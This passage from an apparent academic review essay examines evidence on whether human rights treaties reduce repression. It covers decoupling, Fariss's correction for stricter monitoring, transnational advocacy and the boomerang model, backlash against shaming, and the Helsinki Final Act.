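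Powell and Staton tested this with yearly data on states from 1987 to 2000. They counted torture as systematic if there were at least 50 reported acts in a year. The estimated probability that a state had both ratified the convention without reservations and tortured systematically was 0.68 where law and order was weak and 0.49 where it was strong. They found a similar drop, from 0.63 to 0.44, when they measured trust in courts by the share of a country's money that people keep in forms other than cash, since people who don't expect courts to enforce a bank's promises tend to hold banknotes. Three measures of judicial independence based on US State Department reports showed smaller drops, one of them too small to distinguish from chance.

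The consistent finding was that states with better courts tortured less. This supports the view that courts restrain torturers, but it is weaker evidence about treaties, because effective courts might have protected prisoners just as well under an ordinary criminal code. Powell and Staton acknowledge that the evidence that good courts discourage governments from ratifying was weak. If they are nonetheless right, judicial reform that would help courts enforce a treaty also makes a government warier of joining it.

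Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter's *Contentious Compliance* (2019) examines what happens once people protest, which neither the model nor Simmons's calculation covers. It treats repression as one side of a conflict between a government and its opponents. A treaty makes a government more likely to answer for abuses in court, which gives it a reason to repress less. But opponents who expect milder treatment may protest more, which gives a nervous government a reason to repress again. Conrad and Ritter conclude that treaties can improve rights by altering this conflict. In a 2013 article, they found that the torture convention improved protection under leaders who were secure in office but made no difference under insecure ones.

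That finding complicates Simmons's prediction, because countries in transition tend to have insecure leaders. The two are partly compatible, because a popular president in a new democracy may be personally secure while the country's institutions are still unsettled. But the finding suggests that the middle group of countries is too broad, and that a treaty may help protesters least when the government is struggling to stay in power.

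### The 2012 symposium

In 2012 the NYU Journal of International Law and Politics published papers from an October 2011 symposium on Simmons's book. In one of the friendlier papers, *Beth Simmons's Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Howse and Teitel (2012) praise the book as a leading example of a "beyond compliance" perspective. They are interested in all the ways a treaty affects people inside a state and works through them. Simmons's own tests go some way in this direction, because they measure whether practice moved towards the treaty's requirements rather than whether the state fully met them.

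In *Ersatz Treaties*, the lawyer Edward Swaine (2012) asks why any of this requires a treaty. A country could write its own bill of rights, borrow one from Canada, or copy a treaty's text into its constitution without joining the treaty. People could then lobby and sue under domestic law, which judges would probably find more familiar. Swaine also thinks the agenda effect is limited, because a treaty close to what the government already planned adds little, while one too far from local priorities makes no progress. Governments can stall after signing, too, as the United States did for about forty years before ratifying the Genocide Convention.

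Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, replies that domestic law and treaties reinforce each other, and that treaties often inspire the domestic law. In earlier work with Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, Simmons compared national constitutions with the civil and political rights covenant. Countries that ratified it later wrote constitutions that resembled it more closely than their earlier ones did, and more closely than those of countries that did not ratify. Ratification was also linked to better practice, both directly and through these constitutional changes. Swaine, however, cites a study by David Law and Mila Versteeg suggesting that the covenant may have reflected trends already under way in constitutions. If so, some of the resemblance would have appeared without the covenant.

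Joel Trachtman objected to Simmons that governments that intend to protect rights don't need a treaty, while those that don't intend to will ignore it. Simmons replies that even a treaty that duplicates existing protections gives people more places to challenge the government and more bodies to monitor it. A treaty can also be used after the government that ratified it has left power, whatever that government intended. The book gives the example of Chile, where Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the torture convention and later governments used it to hold him to account.

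Why would a repressive government ratify a treaty that could cause it such trouble at home? Trachtman suggested that other states reward ratification in some way. Simmons and Richard Nielsen looked for such rewards and found virtually no sign that ratifying the civil and political rights covenant or the torture convention brought more aid, trade or investment. They also went through 3,625 daily US State Department press briefings from 1991 to 2008 and found that the department ignored these ratifications completely. Simmons's preferred explanation is that most governments ratify sincerely, while some insincere ones follow their neighbours or think only of the short term.

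Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue that an authoritarian government may sign the torture convention and then deliberately violate it to show its opponents how much it will risk to stay in power. This would explain why, among stable autocracies between 1985 and 1996, those that had ratified the convention scored about 0.4 of a point worse on a five-point torture scale than those that had not. Simmons finds the theory implausible because a government sending such a message would advertise its torture, and almost all governments deny it. That is a good point, although opponents may know what happens in the prisons even when the government publicly denies it.

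Simmons also presented new survey evidence that treaties affect public attitudes. Respondents in the United States and Colombia said whether their country should follow rules limiting psychological abuse of detainees, even at some cost to intelligence gathering. Some of them read that the torture convention, which their country had ratified, outlawed such abuse. In the United States, 67 percent of this group supported following the rules, compared with 56 percent of the other respondents. In Colombia, the figures were 50 and 37 percent. The respondents were mostly people at universities and international relations conferences, who probably care more about treaties than the average voter.

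Outside the symposium, *Simmons, social mobilization, and the civil rights movement*, in *Humanity*, accepted that treaties may help movements but asked what alternatives Simmons was comparing them with. A group that spends five years preparing a treaty case might have achieved more by organising a strike or founding a party. The statistical tests compare countries that ratified with countries that did not, so they cannot show whether activists chose the best tactic.

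Simmons (2023), in *Mobilizing Civil Rights*, again argues that rights improve where people have the motive and the means to demand them, and that ratified treaties help with both. The chapter attributes some of the most insistent doubts to law scholars who are generally sceptical of quantitative methods, but at least one of the lawyers' objections is statistical. Eric Posner had pointed out in the symposium that the book tested only a handful of treaty provisions, and that governments may comply less with the ones outsiders find hard to measure. The book found gains in school enrolment, which is easy to count, but little change in the fairness of trials, which is not. Simmons replied by asking whether Posner wanted more research or less, which does not answer the objection.

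## Ratification without change in practice

Simmons found modest improvements after ratification, but other researchers have found that governments often ratify human rights treaties and treat their people no better than before. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, cite Guatemala, whose government had ratified all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992 and whose abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. How typical Guatemala is depends partly on how researchers measure repression, and they disagree about that.

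### What decoupling means

Decoupling means adopting a rule on paper without changing practice. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui trace it to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, *Institutionalized Organizations*. Sociologists in this tradition argue that organisations often copy accepted models to look legitimate, whether or not the models are useful to them. A company might publish an equal-pay policy because respectable companies have one, but still set salaries as it always has. Later sociologists applied the idea to states, which may ratify a treaty because respectable states do.

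A government can also break a treaty because it is unable to keep it. A new president might order the police to stop beating suspects, only for provincial commanders to ignore the order and the ministry to have no inspectors to send. In another country the police may obey, but only after ten years of retraining. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, points out that abusive habits can outlast the government that started them, because the same junior officials often stay in their posts.

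All three situations look much the same from outside, because the state has ratified the treaty and prisoners are still beaten, but they call for different responses. Campaigners may end decoupling by embarrassing the president, but they can't give the president control of the police.

Hathaway tried to reduce the role of inability and delay by studying treaties that have fairly clear requirements and cover abuses committed mostly by the state's own agents, and by using data that follow countries for nearly forty years.

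### Why a repressive government would ratify

Hathaway describes ratification as partly "position taking". Like a politician's speech in favour of temperance, it pleases an audience but need not change anything. Other states seldom punish a government for ignoring a torture convention, and the government has even less to fear if its own citizens cannot invoke the treaty in court or in a free press. Ratifying may also reduce pressure for real reform.

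According to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, most of the core treaties came into force during the Cold War, when many governments could count on a superpower to defend or overlook whatever they did at home. As more states ratified, the holdouts began to look deviant.

Simmons and Nielsen found no evidence that ratifiers are rewarded with aid, trade or diplomatic praise, which counts against this account. The account could still be right, because a government that expects ratification to impose no burden needs very little in return.

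The optional parts of the torture convention provide better evidence. A state can agree to let other states (Article 21) or individuals (Article 22) file complaints against it. The table gives Hathaway's figures for countries that scored 6 or more out of 10 for democracy.

| Recorded torture | Had ratified the torture convention | Had also accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
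| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (rampant) | 51% | 2% |

States with the worst torture records ratified the Convention against Torture about as often as those with the best, but they almost never accepted Article 21, which lets other states file complaints. The pattern is nearly identical for Article 22, which covers individual complaints, because 42 of the 45 states that accepted Article 21 accepted Article 22 in the same year. Governments that tortured seem to have been careful about which commitments others could use against them. Consistent with this, Powell and Staton found that states with weak courts were more likely to both ratify and torture.

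### Do ratifiers behave better?

Hathaway's database covers 166 countries from 1960 to 1999. It measures genocide, torture, the fairness of trials, civil liberties and the share of men in parliament. Hathaway scored torture from 1 to 5 by reading the US State Department's annual human rights reports.

On simple averages, countries that had ratified a UN treaty looked slightly better than those that had not. For the torture convention, ratifiers scored 2.70 and non-ratifiers 2.76, hardly a difference on a scale where higher is worse. Hathaway names Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the ratifiers with well-documented abuses. Countries that had ratified the separate inter-American torture convention looked worse than their neighbours that had not, at 3.26 against 2.96.

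We can't tell what a treaty achieved from averages, because a rich, peaceful democracy may both ratify more treaties and torture less. Hathaway therefore estimated how each country's score changed with the number of years since ratification, controlling for democracy, income, war, population, foreign aid and the previous year's score. Most versions of the analysis also controlled for characteristics of each country that don't change over time.

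No treaty was reliably associated with better practice across the whole group of countries. For most treaties, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Where there was a clear relationship, ratification was usually associated with worse practice, as with the genocide convention and the inter-American torture convention. These results were somewhat sensitive to the choice of controls. The genocide convention result lost significance when Hathaway stopped controlling for countries' fixed characteristics, while the UN torture convention was associated with significantly worse scores only without those controls.

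Most of the coefficients show the direction of a relationship but not its size in everyday terms. Women's representation is an exception because the outcome is a percentage. In full democracies, each year since ratification of the convention on women's political rights was associated with an extra rise of 0.04 percentage points in the share of women in parliament. At that rate, the extra gain would take 25 years to reach one percentage point.

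Among the most democratic countries, ratification was also associated with less genocide and, for one treaty, more civil liberty, but with more torture than expected. Most of the favorable results disappeared when Hathaway included less complete democracies.

Hathaway was careful not to conclude that treaties cause abuse, because countries with worse records may be more eager to ratify, and observers may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. Correcting for the first problem requires an instrumental variable like those Simmons later used, and Hathaway had not found one. This may partly explain why the two reached different conclusions.

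### Ties to international civil society

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also asked whether a country's links to international NGOs matter separately from its treaties. They graded 153 states each year from 1976 to 1999 on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 meant that repression was rare. For each state they counted how many of the six main UN treaties it had ratified and how many international NGOs had members among its citizens. They controlled for income, democracy, population, trade and past repression.

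More treaties were associated with worse repression, and more NGO memberships with less. On the model's underlying scale, where lower values mean more repression, each additional treaty was associated with a drop of 0.069 and each additional membership with a rise of 0.0003. About 230 memberships would therefore offset one treaty, and the average state had 495 memberships.

The next table shows the estimated chance that an otherwise average state practised widespread repression, the middle grade on the scale. A state with "strong ties" had more NGO memberships than three quarters of states.

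| | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, no NGO ties | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong ties | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy, no NGO ties | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong ties | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the worsening "radical decoupling". They suggest that some governments use ratification as a shield, because a government that has just joined a treaty is harder to criticise. In other cases the treaty may fail to stop a decline that was already under way, and their data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

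Their finding about NGOs supports the idea of a compliance constituency. They argue that civil society supplies the enforcement that the treaties lack. People in well-connected countries are more likely to know their rights and to find ways to publicise abuses, and governments find it harder to dismiss criticism as foreign interference once they have endorsed the principle. A promise that a government made with little effort can then become hard to break.

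The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. A government that represses its people less will also let them join more organisations, so some of the influence may run the other way. The count isn't limited to human rights groups, so many of those 495 memberships must be in bodies with no interest in prisons. Most importantly, the model adds the effects of treaties and NGO ties separately, so it doesn't test whether ratification helps more where domestic groups are strong, as it should if they use treaties as tools. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expect NGO pressure to work whether or not a government has ratified anything.

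### Did the monitors get stricter?

Both studies depend on annual reports by the State Department and, to a lesser extent, Amnesty International. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that the people who write these reports have come to look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more acts as abuse. Fariss calls the expectations they apply the "standard of accountability".

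In the reports on Guatemala, the section on torture grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. A widely used dataset rated torture there as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. The 2001 rating may reflect an increase in torture or just the longer section. Legal definitions have changed too. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

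If the standard rises while governments improve, the scores can stay flat. Fariss's model tries to separate the two. It treats a country's true respect for rights in a given year, θ, as something nobody observes directly. The chance that a source gives the country grade *k* or worse is

F(α − βθ)

where F is a curve that turns any number into a probability, β measures how closely the source follows true respect, and α is the threshold for that grade. A higher α means a stricter source.

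If a source has β = 1 and α = 0, and a country has θ = 0, the chance of a bad grade is 50 percent. If the country improves to θ = 1 and the source doesn't change, the chance falls to 27 percent. But if α also rises to 1, the chance is 50 percent again, so the source's grades don't reflect the improvement.

The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether α or θ has changed, so some of the model's thresholds have to be fixed. Fariss used thirteen measures of repression. Eight came from the monitors' reports, and Fariss allowed their thresholds to vary from year to year. The other five recorded extreme events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions, and Fariss kept their thresholds fixed. Fariss justifies this on the grounds that mass killings are easier to identify than torture, and that the researchers who compile lists of these events revise them when new evidence appears.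 The State Department's past annual reports are not revised in this way.

The model fits the data much better when its thresholds can drift, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. In this version, respect for rights declines until the late 1970s and improves after that. Most of the report-based measures became stricter over time. A measure of political imprisonment did not, which makes sense because Amnesty had focused on political prisoners from the start.

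The correction also changes the result for treaties. Many countries ratified in the 1980s and 1990s, so comparing their records before and after ratification means comparing a period of lenient monitoring with a stricter one. Using corrected scores, Fariss found that ratifying the torture convention was associated with greater respect for rights. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2017) reports a positive relationship for UN human rights treaties more generally, across a variety of measures and models.

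Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's own results offer some support for this. In one version of their analysis they allowed for anything that affected all countries in a given year, which would include stricter monitoring. The link between treaties and repression halved and was no longer statistically significant, while the link with NGO ties remained strong. (That version also left out past repression, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

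They had also checked whether ratification itself attracted more scrutiny, by comparing the length of the State Department's torture sections in a random sample of countries, and saw no systematic change. Yet in 11 of the 14 sampled countries that had ratified the torture convention, the section was longer about three years after ratification than three years before. The reports were clearly growing, though ratification may have had nothing to do with it.

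The main objection to Fariss concerns the fixed thresholds. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued that rare mass killings dominate the model's results. They replaced the data on lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they gave all the measures similar weight, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied in 2019 that they had misunderstood the standard of accountability, which is about how monitors write their reports, not how academics later code them.

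Cingranelli and Filippov's objection is serious. A government that stops massacring villagers and starts torturing dissidents in police stations has improved in one way and worsened in another, and a single score depends on how much weight each change gets. The model assumes that both reflect one underlying level of repression. Even so, the old scores look unreliable, because it is hard to read the Guatemalan reports and believe that "frequent" meant the same thing in 1981 as in 2001.

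### Treaties in other fields

Treaties in fields other than human rights have also had disappointing results. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a synthesis of 224 studies in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, titled *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception and consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results.

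This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that ambitious commitments need someone to punish violations. It is weaker evidence about enforcement by domestic groups, because "enforcement mechanism" here means one that negotiators write into the treaty. A treaty without one may still be enforceable in countries where judges apply it directly, but ineffective in others. The synthesis also inherits the weaknesses of the studies it combines, so any that relied on uncorrected human rights scores could have made human rights treaties look less effective than they were.

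### What the dispute means for domestic enforcement

If Fariss is right, the claim that ratification tends to make repression worse loses most of its support. That removes an objection to the constituency argument, but it doesn't show that domestic groups caused the improvement. The selection problem applies to the corrected scores too.

An average effect of zero can also hide improvement in countries where local groups can use the treaty. Suppose ratification improves a country's score by 1 point in the fifth of countries with such groups, and worsens it by 0.25 points everywhere else. The average effect is then exactly zero (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25). To detect the improvement, researchers would have to compare the effect of ratification in countries with strong and weak domestic groups, using reliable scores. Hathaway's separate results for full democracies come closest to this comparison,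 and they are mixed.

Such a comparison would have another measurement problem, because Amnesty International and the State Department get much of their information from local NGOs. A country with active NGOs can therefore look worse than an equally abusive country without them. Studies that use scores based on their reports may understate what NGOs achieve, which makes Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's positive finding about NGO ties somewhat more impressive. Fariss's correction doesn't remove this bias, because its thresholds vary by year but not by country.

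## Pressure through allies abroad

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found less repression in countries with more ties to international NGOs, but their figures don't show how those ties might help. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink had offered an explanation in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). In what they called the boomerang pattern, domestic groups whose government ignores them seek allies abroad, who put pressure on that government.

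### How the boomerang works

Suppose the police in a dictatorship are beating trade unionists.

1. The union complains to judges, ministers and newspapers, and gets nowhere.
2. It sends names, dates and medical reports to NGOs in other countries.
3. Those NGOs check the evidence, publish it and lobby their own politicians.
4. A foreign government or an international body then presses the dictatorship, for example by holding back a loan.

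E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes this use of allies abroad as a local-international-local route. In terms of Dai's model, the allies supply leverage that the unionists lack as voters, but the union itself is still the compliance constituency.

Keck and Sikkink name four tactics that such networks use.

| Tactic | What campaigners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
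| Information politics | Get credible facts quickly to people who can act on them | Amnesty International published lists of people missing in Argentina |
| Symbolic politics | Use an image or story that makes distant events understandable | Mothers of the missing wore white headscarves in the main square of Buenos Aires |
| Leverage politics | Persuade a powerful actor to apply pressure | Environmental groups lobbied the World Bank, which in 1985 suspended payments for a road and settlement project in the Brazilian Amazon |
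| Accountability politics | Hold a government to its own stated principles | Monitoring groups in the Soviet bloc cited the human rights clauses their governments had signed in 1975 |

Only accountability politics depends on an earlier commitment by the target government. The other three tactics can work against a government that has promised nothing, so a successful boomerang campaign isn't necessarily evidence that a treaty mattered.

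### Argentina under the junta

Argentina's armed forces seized power in March 1976. Soldiers and police abducted people they considered subversive, held them in secret centres, and tortured and killed many of them, while officials denied knowing where they were. Judges rejected almost all the families' petitions. An official commission later documented 8,960 disappearances, and human rights groups put the total nearer 30,000.

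Relatives and local organisations, such as the Permanent Assembly for Human Rights, collected the first case files, and exiles carried testimony abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission in November 1976 and published its findings the following March. In April 1977 the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo began gathering outside the presidential palace to demand news of their children.

In early 1977 the Carter administration cut planned military aid to Argentina because of human rights abuses, and Congress went on to ban military aid from the end of September 1978. The US Export-Import Bank held back financing for a large dam's turbines. Vice-President Walter Mondale then told the junta's leader, Jorge Videla, that the financing could go ahead if Argentina admitted the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The commission visited in September 1979. People queued in the street to testify,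 and it received more than 5,000 complaints.

Keck and Sikkink credit this pressure with helping to curb the disappearances. The timing only partly supports this. Most of the disappearances occurred in 1976 and 1977, and the number fell steeply in 1978, after the first cut in aid but well before the commission arrived. By then the army had also killed, jailed or driven out much of the armed left, so it may have wanted to abduct fewer people. The invitation to the commission is easier to attribute to foreign pressure, because the junta got the dam financing in return.

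Argentina's junta gave up power in 1983, after losing the Falklands War, and foreign criticism of its human rights record contributed little to its fall. But the files that relatives and NGOs had compiled helped the new government's truth commission, and in 1985 a civilian court convicted five of the junta's leaders. Outside pressure had helped local groups survive and gather evidence until a government and courts were willing to use it.

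Argentina did not ratify the American Convention on Human Rights until 1984. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights could still examine the country's record under a 1948 declaration that applied to every member of the Organization of American States, but it needed the junta's consent to visit. The case is therefore good evidence that foreign allies can help a domestic group, but only weak evidence that ratification does.

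Keck and Sikkink contrast Argentina with Mexico, where troops killed student protesters in 1968, ten days before the Mexico City Olympics. The killings drew little foreign condemnation. No network yet existed to document them and pass the evidence on, so other governments could easily accept the official account.

### The spiral model

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended the boomerang model into five phases, with repeated pressure moving a government from one to the next.

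1. **Repression.** The government abuses people, and outsiders know too little to respond.
2. **Denial.** Campaigners publicise the abuses. The government rejects the criticism as interference in its internal affairs.
3. **Tactical concessions.** It frees some prisoners or admits a delegation, hoping to recover aid or quieten its critics. Local groups use the opening to organise.
4. **Prescriptive status.** It ratifies treaties, changes its laws and accepts that the rules apply to it, although abuses continue.
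5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Officials follow the rules as a matter of routine.

The model relies heavily on the third phase. Leaders expect to give up little by making concessions, but once they have talked about rights to please foreigners, people at home can quote them. Ratification comes only in the fourth phase, partly as a result of the pressure people have already applied, whereas in Simmons's account a treaty can prompt people to mobilise.

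A government can also make a concession and then withdraw it. In September 1993, China released its most famous dissident, Wei Jingsheng, nine days before the vote on who would host the 2000 Olympics. Gruffydd-Jones notes that many people took this as proof that pressure on China worked. Beijing lost the vote, and the police arrested Wei again the following spring.

Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (2013), in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, revised the model. They widened it to cover great powers, companies and armed groups, and concentrated on the conditions under which actors move from commitment to compliance. The University of Oslo's *HR* lecture slides list five such conditions:

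- whether the state is democratic or authoritarian
- whether it controls its own territory and officials
- whether the people who must carry out the rule answer to the central government
- how much it depends on foreign money or trade
- how much it cares about its standing with other states

The 1999 version predicted that a government's resistance would collapse under pressure from home and abroad. According to *Backlash against human rights shaming* (Snyder 2019), the revision allowed for the possibility that resistance could last in wartime, in autocracies, in very strong or very weak states, and where abuses have deep cultural roots. This is a large concession because these conditions exist in many of the places where people most need outside help.

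### How criticism can backfire

When the Inter-American Commission visited Argentina, the junta's supporters handed out stickers saying that Argentines were "right and human", a pun on the Spanish for "human rights". The slogan implied that criticism of the government was an insult to the whole country.

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, argues that some governments deliberately spread foreign criticism to get this reaction. For *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported 228 of them. It was more than twice as likely to report pressure from the United States as from other Western sources, and it barely mentioned criticism from non-Western countries. When Turkish ministers called the 2009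 crackdown in Xinjiang "genocide", Chinese state media did not report it.

In the four weeks after a diplomatic or military incident with the United States, the newspaper carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times. It almost never passed on reports of specific abuses, such as the torture of a named person. Readers therefore saw mostly general criticism from a rival, often when they already had reason to feel hostile towards it.

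An online experiment in February 2016 tested how 1,200 Chinese participants responded to foreign criticism of women's rights in China. Some read criticism from an American spokeswoman, some read the same words from the African Union, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, participants who read the American criticism were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree that women's rights were not good enough, and 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism made no difference.

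The effect disappeared after participants read that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that the backlash came from people defending their nation, and this may be right. But everyone who had read the criticism got this clarification at the end of the survey, so the first reaction could have worn off on its own.

A later experiment, *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones 2026), suggests that the backlash depends on who hears the criticism. Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they wanted to read. About a third picked one whose headline reported American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, and they tended to be less nationalist than the rest. Gruffydd-Jones then randomly assigned all the participants to read either an article on that criticism or an unrelated one about monster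 films.

The criticism had no clear effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points. A foreign statement that only interested people look up may therefore do little harm, but one that state media promote to everyone may help the government. These reluctant readers also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into China's early handling of the outbreak, which is what a compliance constituency would want.

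Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks the problem goes beyond authoritarian media. He distinguishes guilt, which concerns a bad act that someone can put right, from shame, which implies a flaw in the person or group. People draw some of their self-esteem from their nation or religion, so an outsider who shames the group gives them a reason to defend the practice under attack. Snyder looked at ten recent Human Rights Watch reports and judged that widespread public attitudes lay behind the abuses in every one. If so, even a report that blames only ministers may offend many ordinary people.

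Snyder's most concrete example is female genital cutting in Kenya, which British churches tried to shame their parishioners into abandoning in the 1920s and 1930s. Jomo Kenyatta, later the country's first president, used the campaign as an example of British cultural imperialism. The rate eventually fell to 35 percent in an area where clergy discussed the practice with people, but stayed at around 60 percent in another where they used shaming and excommunication. Other differences between the two areas over seventy years could also explain the gap. Snyder also cites research in which mothers' outside income and access to world media were the strongest predictors of an intention to stop.

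### Why rivals do most of the shaming

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that a government is most likely to listen to criticism from its allies, but they are also the most reluctant to criticise it. As UChicago News' *When does shaming work* summarises the argument, governments usually criticise a friend only when they care strongly about the rule, and do so gently to protect the relationship. They condemn rivals whether or not they care about the rule, because it gives them an advantage. The target can therefore plausibly dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, but has to take a partner's more seriously.

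Terman's evidence includes the universal periodic review, in which governments examine one another's records at the UN Human Rights Council and the state under review says which recommendations it accepts. According to a review of the book in Inside Story, governments respond differently to friends and to geopolitical rivals. In an earlier article, Terman and Erik Voeten found that states accepted recommendations from partners more often than nearly identical ones from other states, which helps rule out the explanation that friends simply ask for easier things. But accepting a recommendation is only another promise, which a government can ignore in practice as easily as it can a treaty.

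The United States had unusual influence over Argentina partly because the junta expected it to be an ally. Washington could withdraw aid and loans that the junta wanted, but had nothing comparable to withdraw from Cuba.

### What defenders of shaming answer

Supporters of the spiral model can reply that they predicted denial, and that a government in the second phase would try to make the public angry. This is reasonable, but the model is hard to test unless it specifies how long denial should last. The 2013 conditions help because they at least identify where denial may last indefinitely.

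Defenders also point to how governments behave. ChinaFile's *China's Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* argues that Beijing puts enormous effort into suppressing foreign condemnation because it wants to tell its people that the rest of the world accepts its rule. The *People's Daily* figures are compatible with this, since a government can broadcast the criticism that suits it and try hard to suppress the rest.

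Local activists often ask for foreign pressure. After Chinese police detained a group of feminists in March 2015, many activists urged the United States to shame the Chinese government publicly. Gruffydd-Jones accepts that concern about foreign reactions may have led to the women's release on bail a month later. Foreign criticism might free a prisoner while making the public less sympathetic to the prisoner's cause, and a public opinion survey would detect only the loss of sympathy.

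Results from China may not apply elsewhere. In some experiments in other countries, people who heard foreign criticism became more critical of their own government. Snyder cites research by Amanda Murdie and David Davis suggesting that shaming works best where domestic civil society is already strong, as the constituency argument implies.

### When outside help strengthens a local group

Foreign pressure is most likely to strengthen a compliance constituency when local people have asked for it, when it comes from a country their government needs, and when it concerns specific acts by specific officials. It also helps if independent newspapers can report what the critics actually said. Gruffydd-Jones similarly recommends that neutral states take the lead and target particular abuses and leaders. In China, however, censors block this kind of criticism, so it might avoid a backlash without winning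 much support.

Pressure is more likely to discredit a local group when it comes from a rival, attacks a popular custom, or seems to have started abroad. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that start abroad. International NGOs hit an obstacle internationally, begin a campaign themselves, and then bring in local partners. The partners may sincerely agree with the campaign, but their government can more easily portray them as working for someone else.

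Many governments have written that accusation into law. Russia's 2012 law required NGOs that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as "foreign agents", a term that suggests spying. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known human rights organisation, for breaching the labelling rules. Ethiopia's 2009 law barred groups that worked on human rights from getting more than 10 percent of their income from abroad. The restriction, which lasted until 2019, forced the Ethiopian Human Rights Council to close most of its offices.

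Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found in *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016) that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had passed laws restricting foreign funding of NGOs over about two decades. Where foreign aid was rising, governments were more likely to pass these laws after a closely fought election. This suggests that governments restrict funding when they think local groups could threaten their hold on power, which is also when those groups would be most useful for enforcing a commitment.

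These laws interrupt the boomerang at its second step, because a group that can't pay its investigators has little evidence to send abroad. Raising money at home would protect it from the foreign-agent label, but people in a poor country may have little to give, and those in a repressive one may not want to be listed as donors.

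## The Helsinki Final Act and the groups that monitored it

The Soviet Union in the 1970s is the hardest test of the idea of a compliance constituency, because it had no free elections and no independent courts. The police could arrest anyone who set up an independent group, so the government didn't need a law against foreign funding. Soviet leaders nevertheless signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, a non-binding text that included promises on human rights, and within a year a few citizens had organised to hold them to it.

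### What the 35 states exchanged

On 1 August 1975 in Helsinki, the leaders of the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, signed the *Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (1975). Albania was the only communist state in Europe that did not sign.

The conference grew out of a Soviet initiative, whose origins Hotta (2026) traces in *Towards a Pan-European Security*. Moscow wanted other states to accept the postwar borders of Eastern Europe, and in Principle III the signatories agreed to regard one another's frontiers as inviolable. In return, the Soviet bloc accepted Principle VII, which promises respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms and confirms the individual's right to know and act upon these rights. But Principle VI rules out intervention in another state's internal affairs, so the Soviet government could cite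 the same document against its critics.

Negotiators sorted the provisions into three groups, or "baskets". The first covered security and the second covered economics, science and the environment. Basket Three covered humanitarian matters and was much more specific than Principle VII. Among other things, governments said they would:

- deal with applications to join relatives abroad as quickly as possible, and reconsider refusals at reasonably short intervals
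- look favourably on requests to leave in order to marry a foreigner
- make foreign newspapers easier to buy and to read in libraries
- give an expelled foreign journalist the reasons for the expulsion

A family that had waited four years for an exit permit could compare its experience with these promises, although words like "reasonably" gave officials wide discretion.

The Final Act is not a treaty. The Centre for European Reform's *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025) notes that its participants call their commitments "politically binding". Many Western commentators expected nothing from it. Floribert Baudet recalls that the *New York Times* called it a sell-out and André Fontaine of *Le Monde* called it a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read".

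### Why Soviet newspapers printed it

Soviet citizens read the Final Act in their newspapers, which printed all of it in August 1975, including the humanitarian articles. The signatories had agreed to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible. Until then, the Soviet Union had published such documents only in special editions that few people saw, even though it had already ratified the UN's two human rights covenants, which are binding treaties.

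That account comes from Lyudmila Alexeyeva (1984), in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, a chapter of her history of Soviet dissent. She suggests that the leaders wanted to boast about the border settlement and thought the human rights movement was finished. Alexeyeva was a dissident guessing at their motives, but her guess is plausible. The leaders seem to have known that Basket Three carried some risk. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the diary of Communist Party official Anatoly Chernyaev records a debate about it within the leadership. The chief Soviet negotiator, Anatoly Kovalev (1995), also described the difficulty of making concessions on human rights in *Russia and Europe*.

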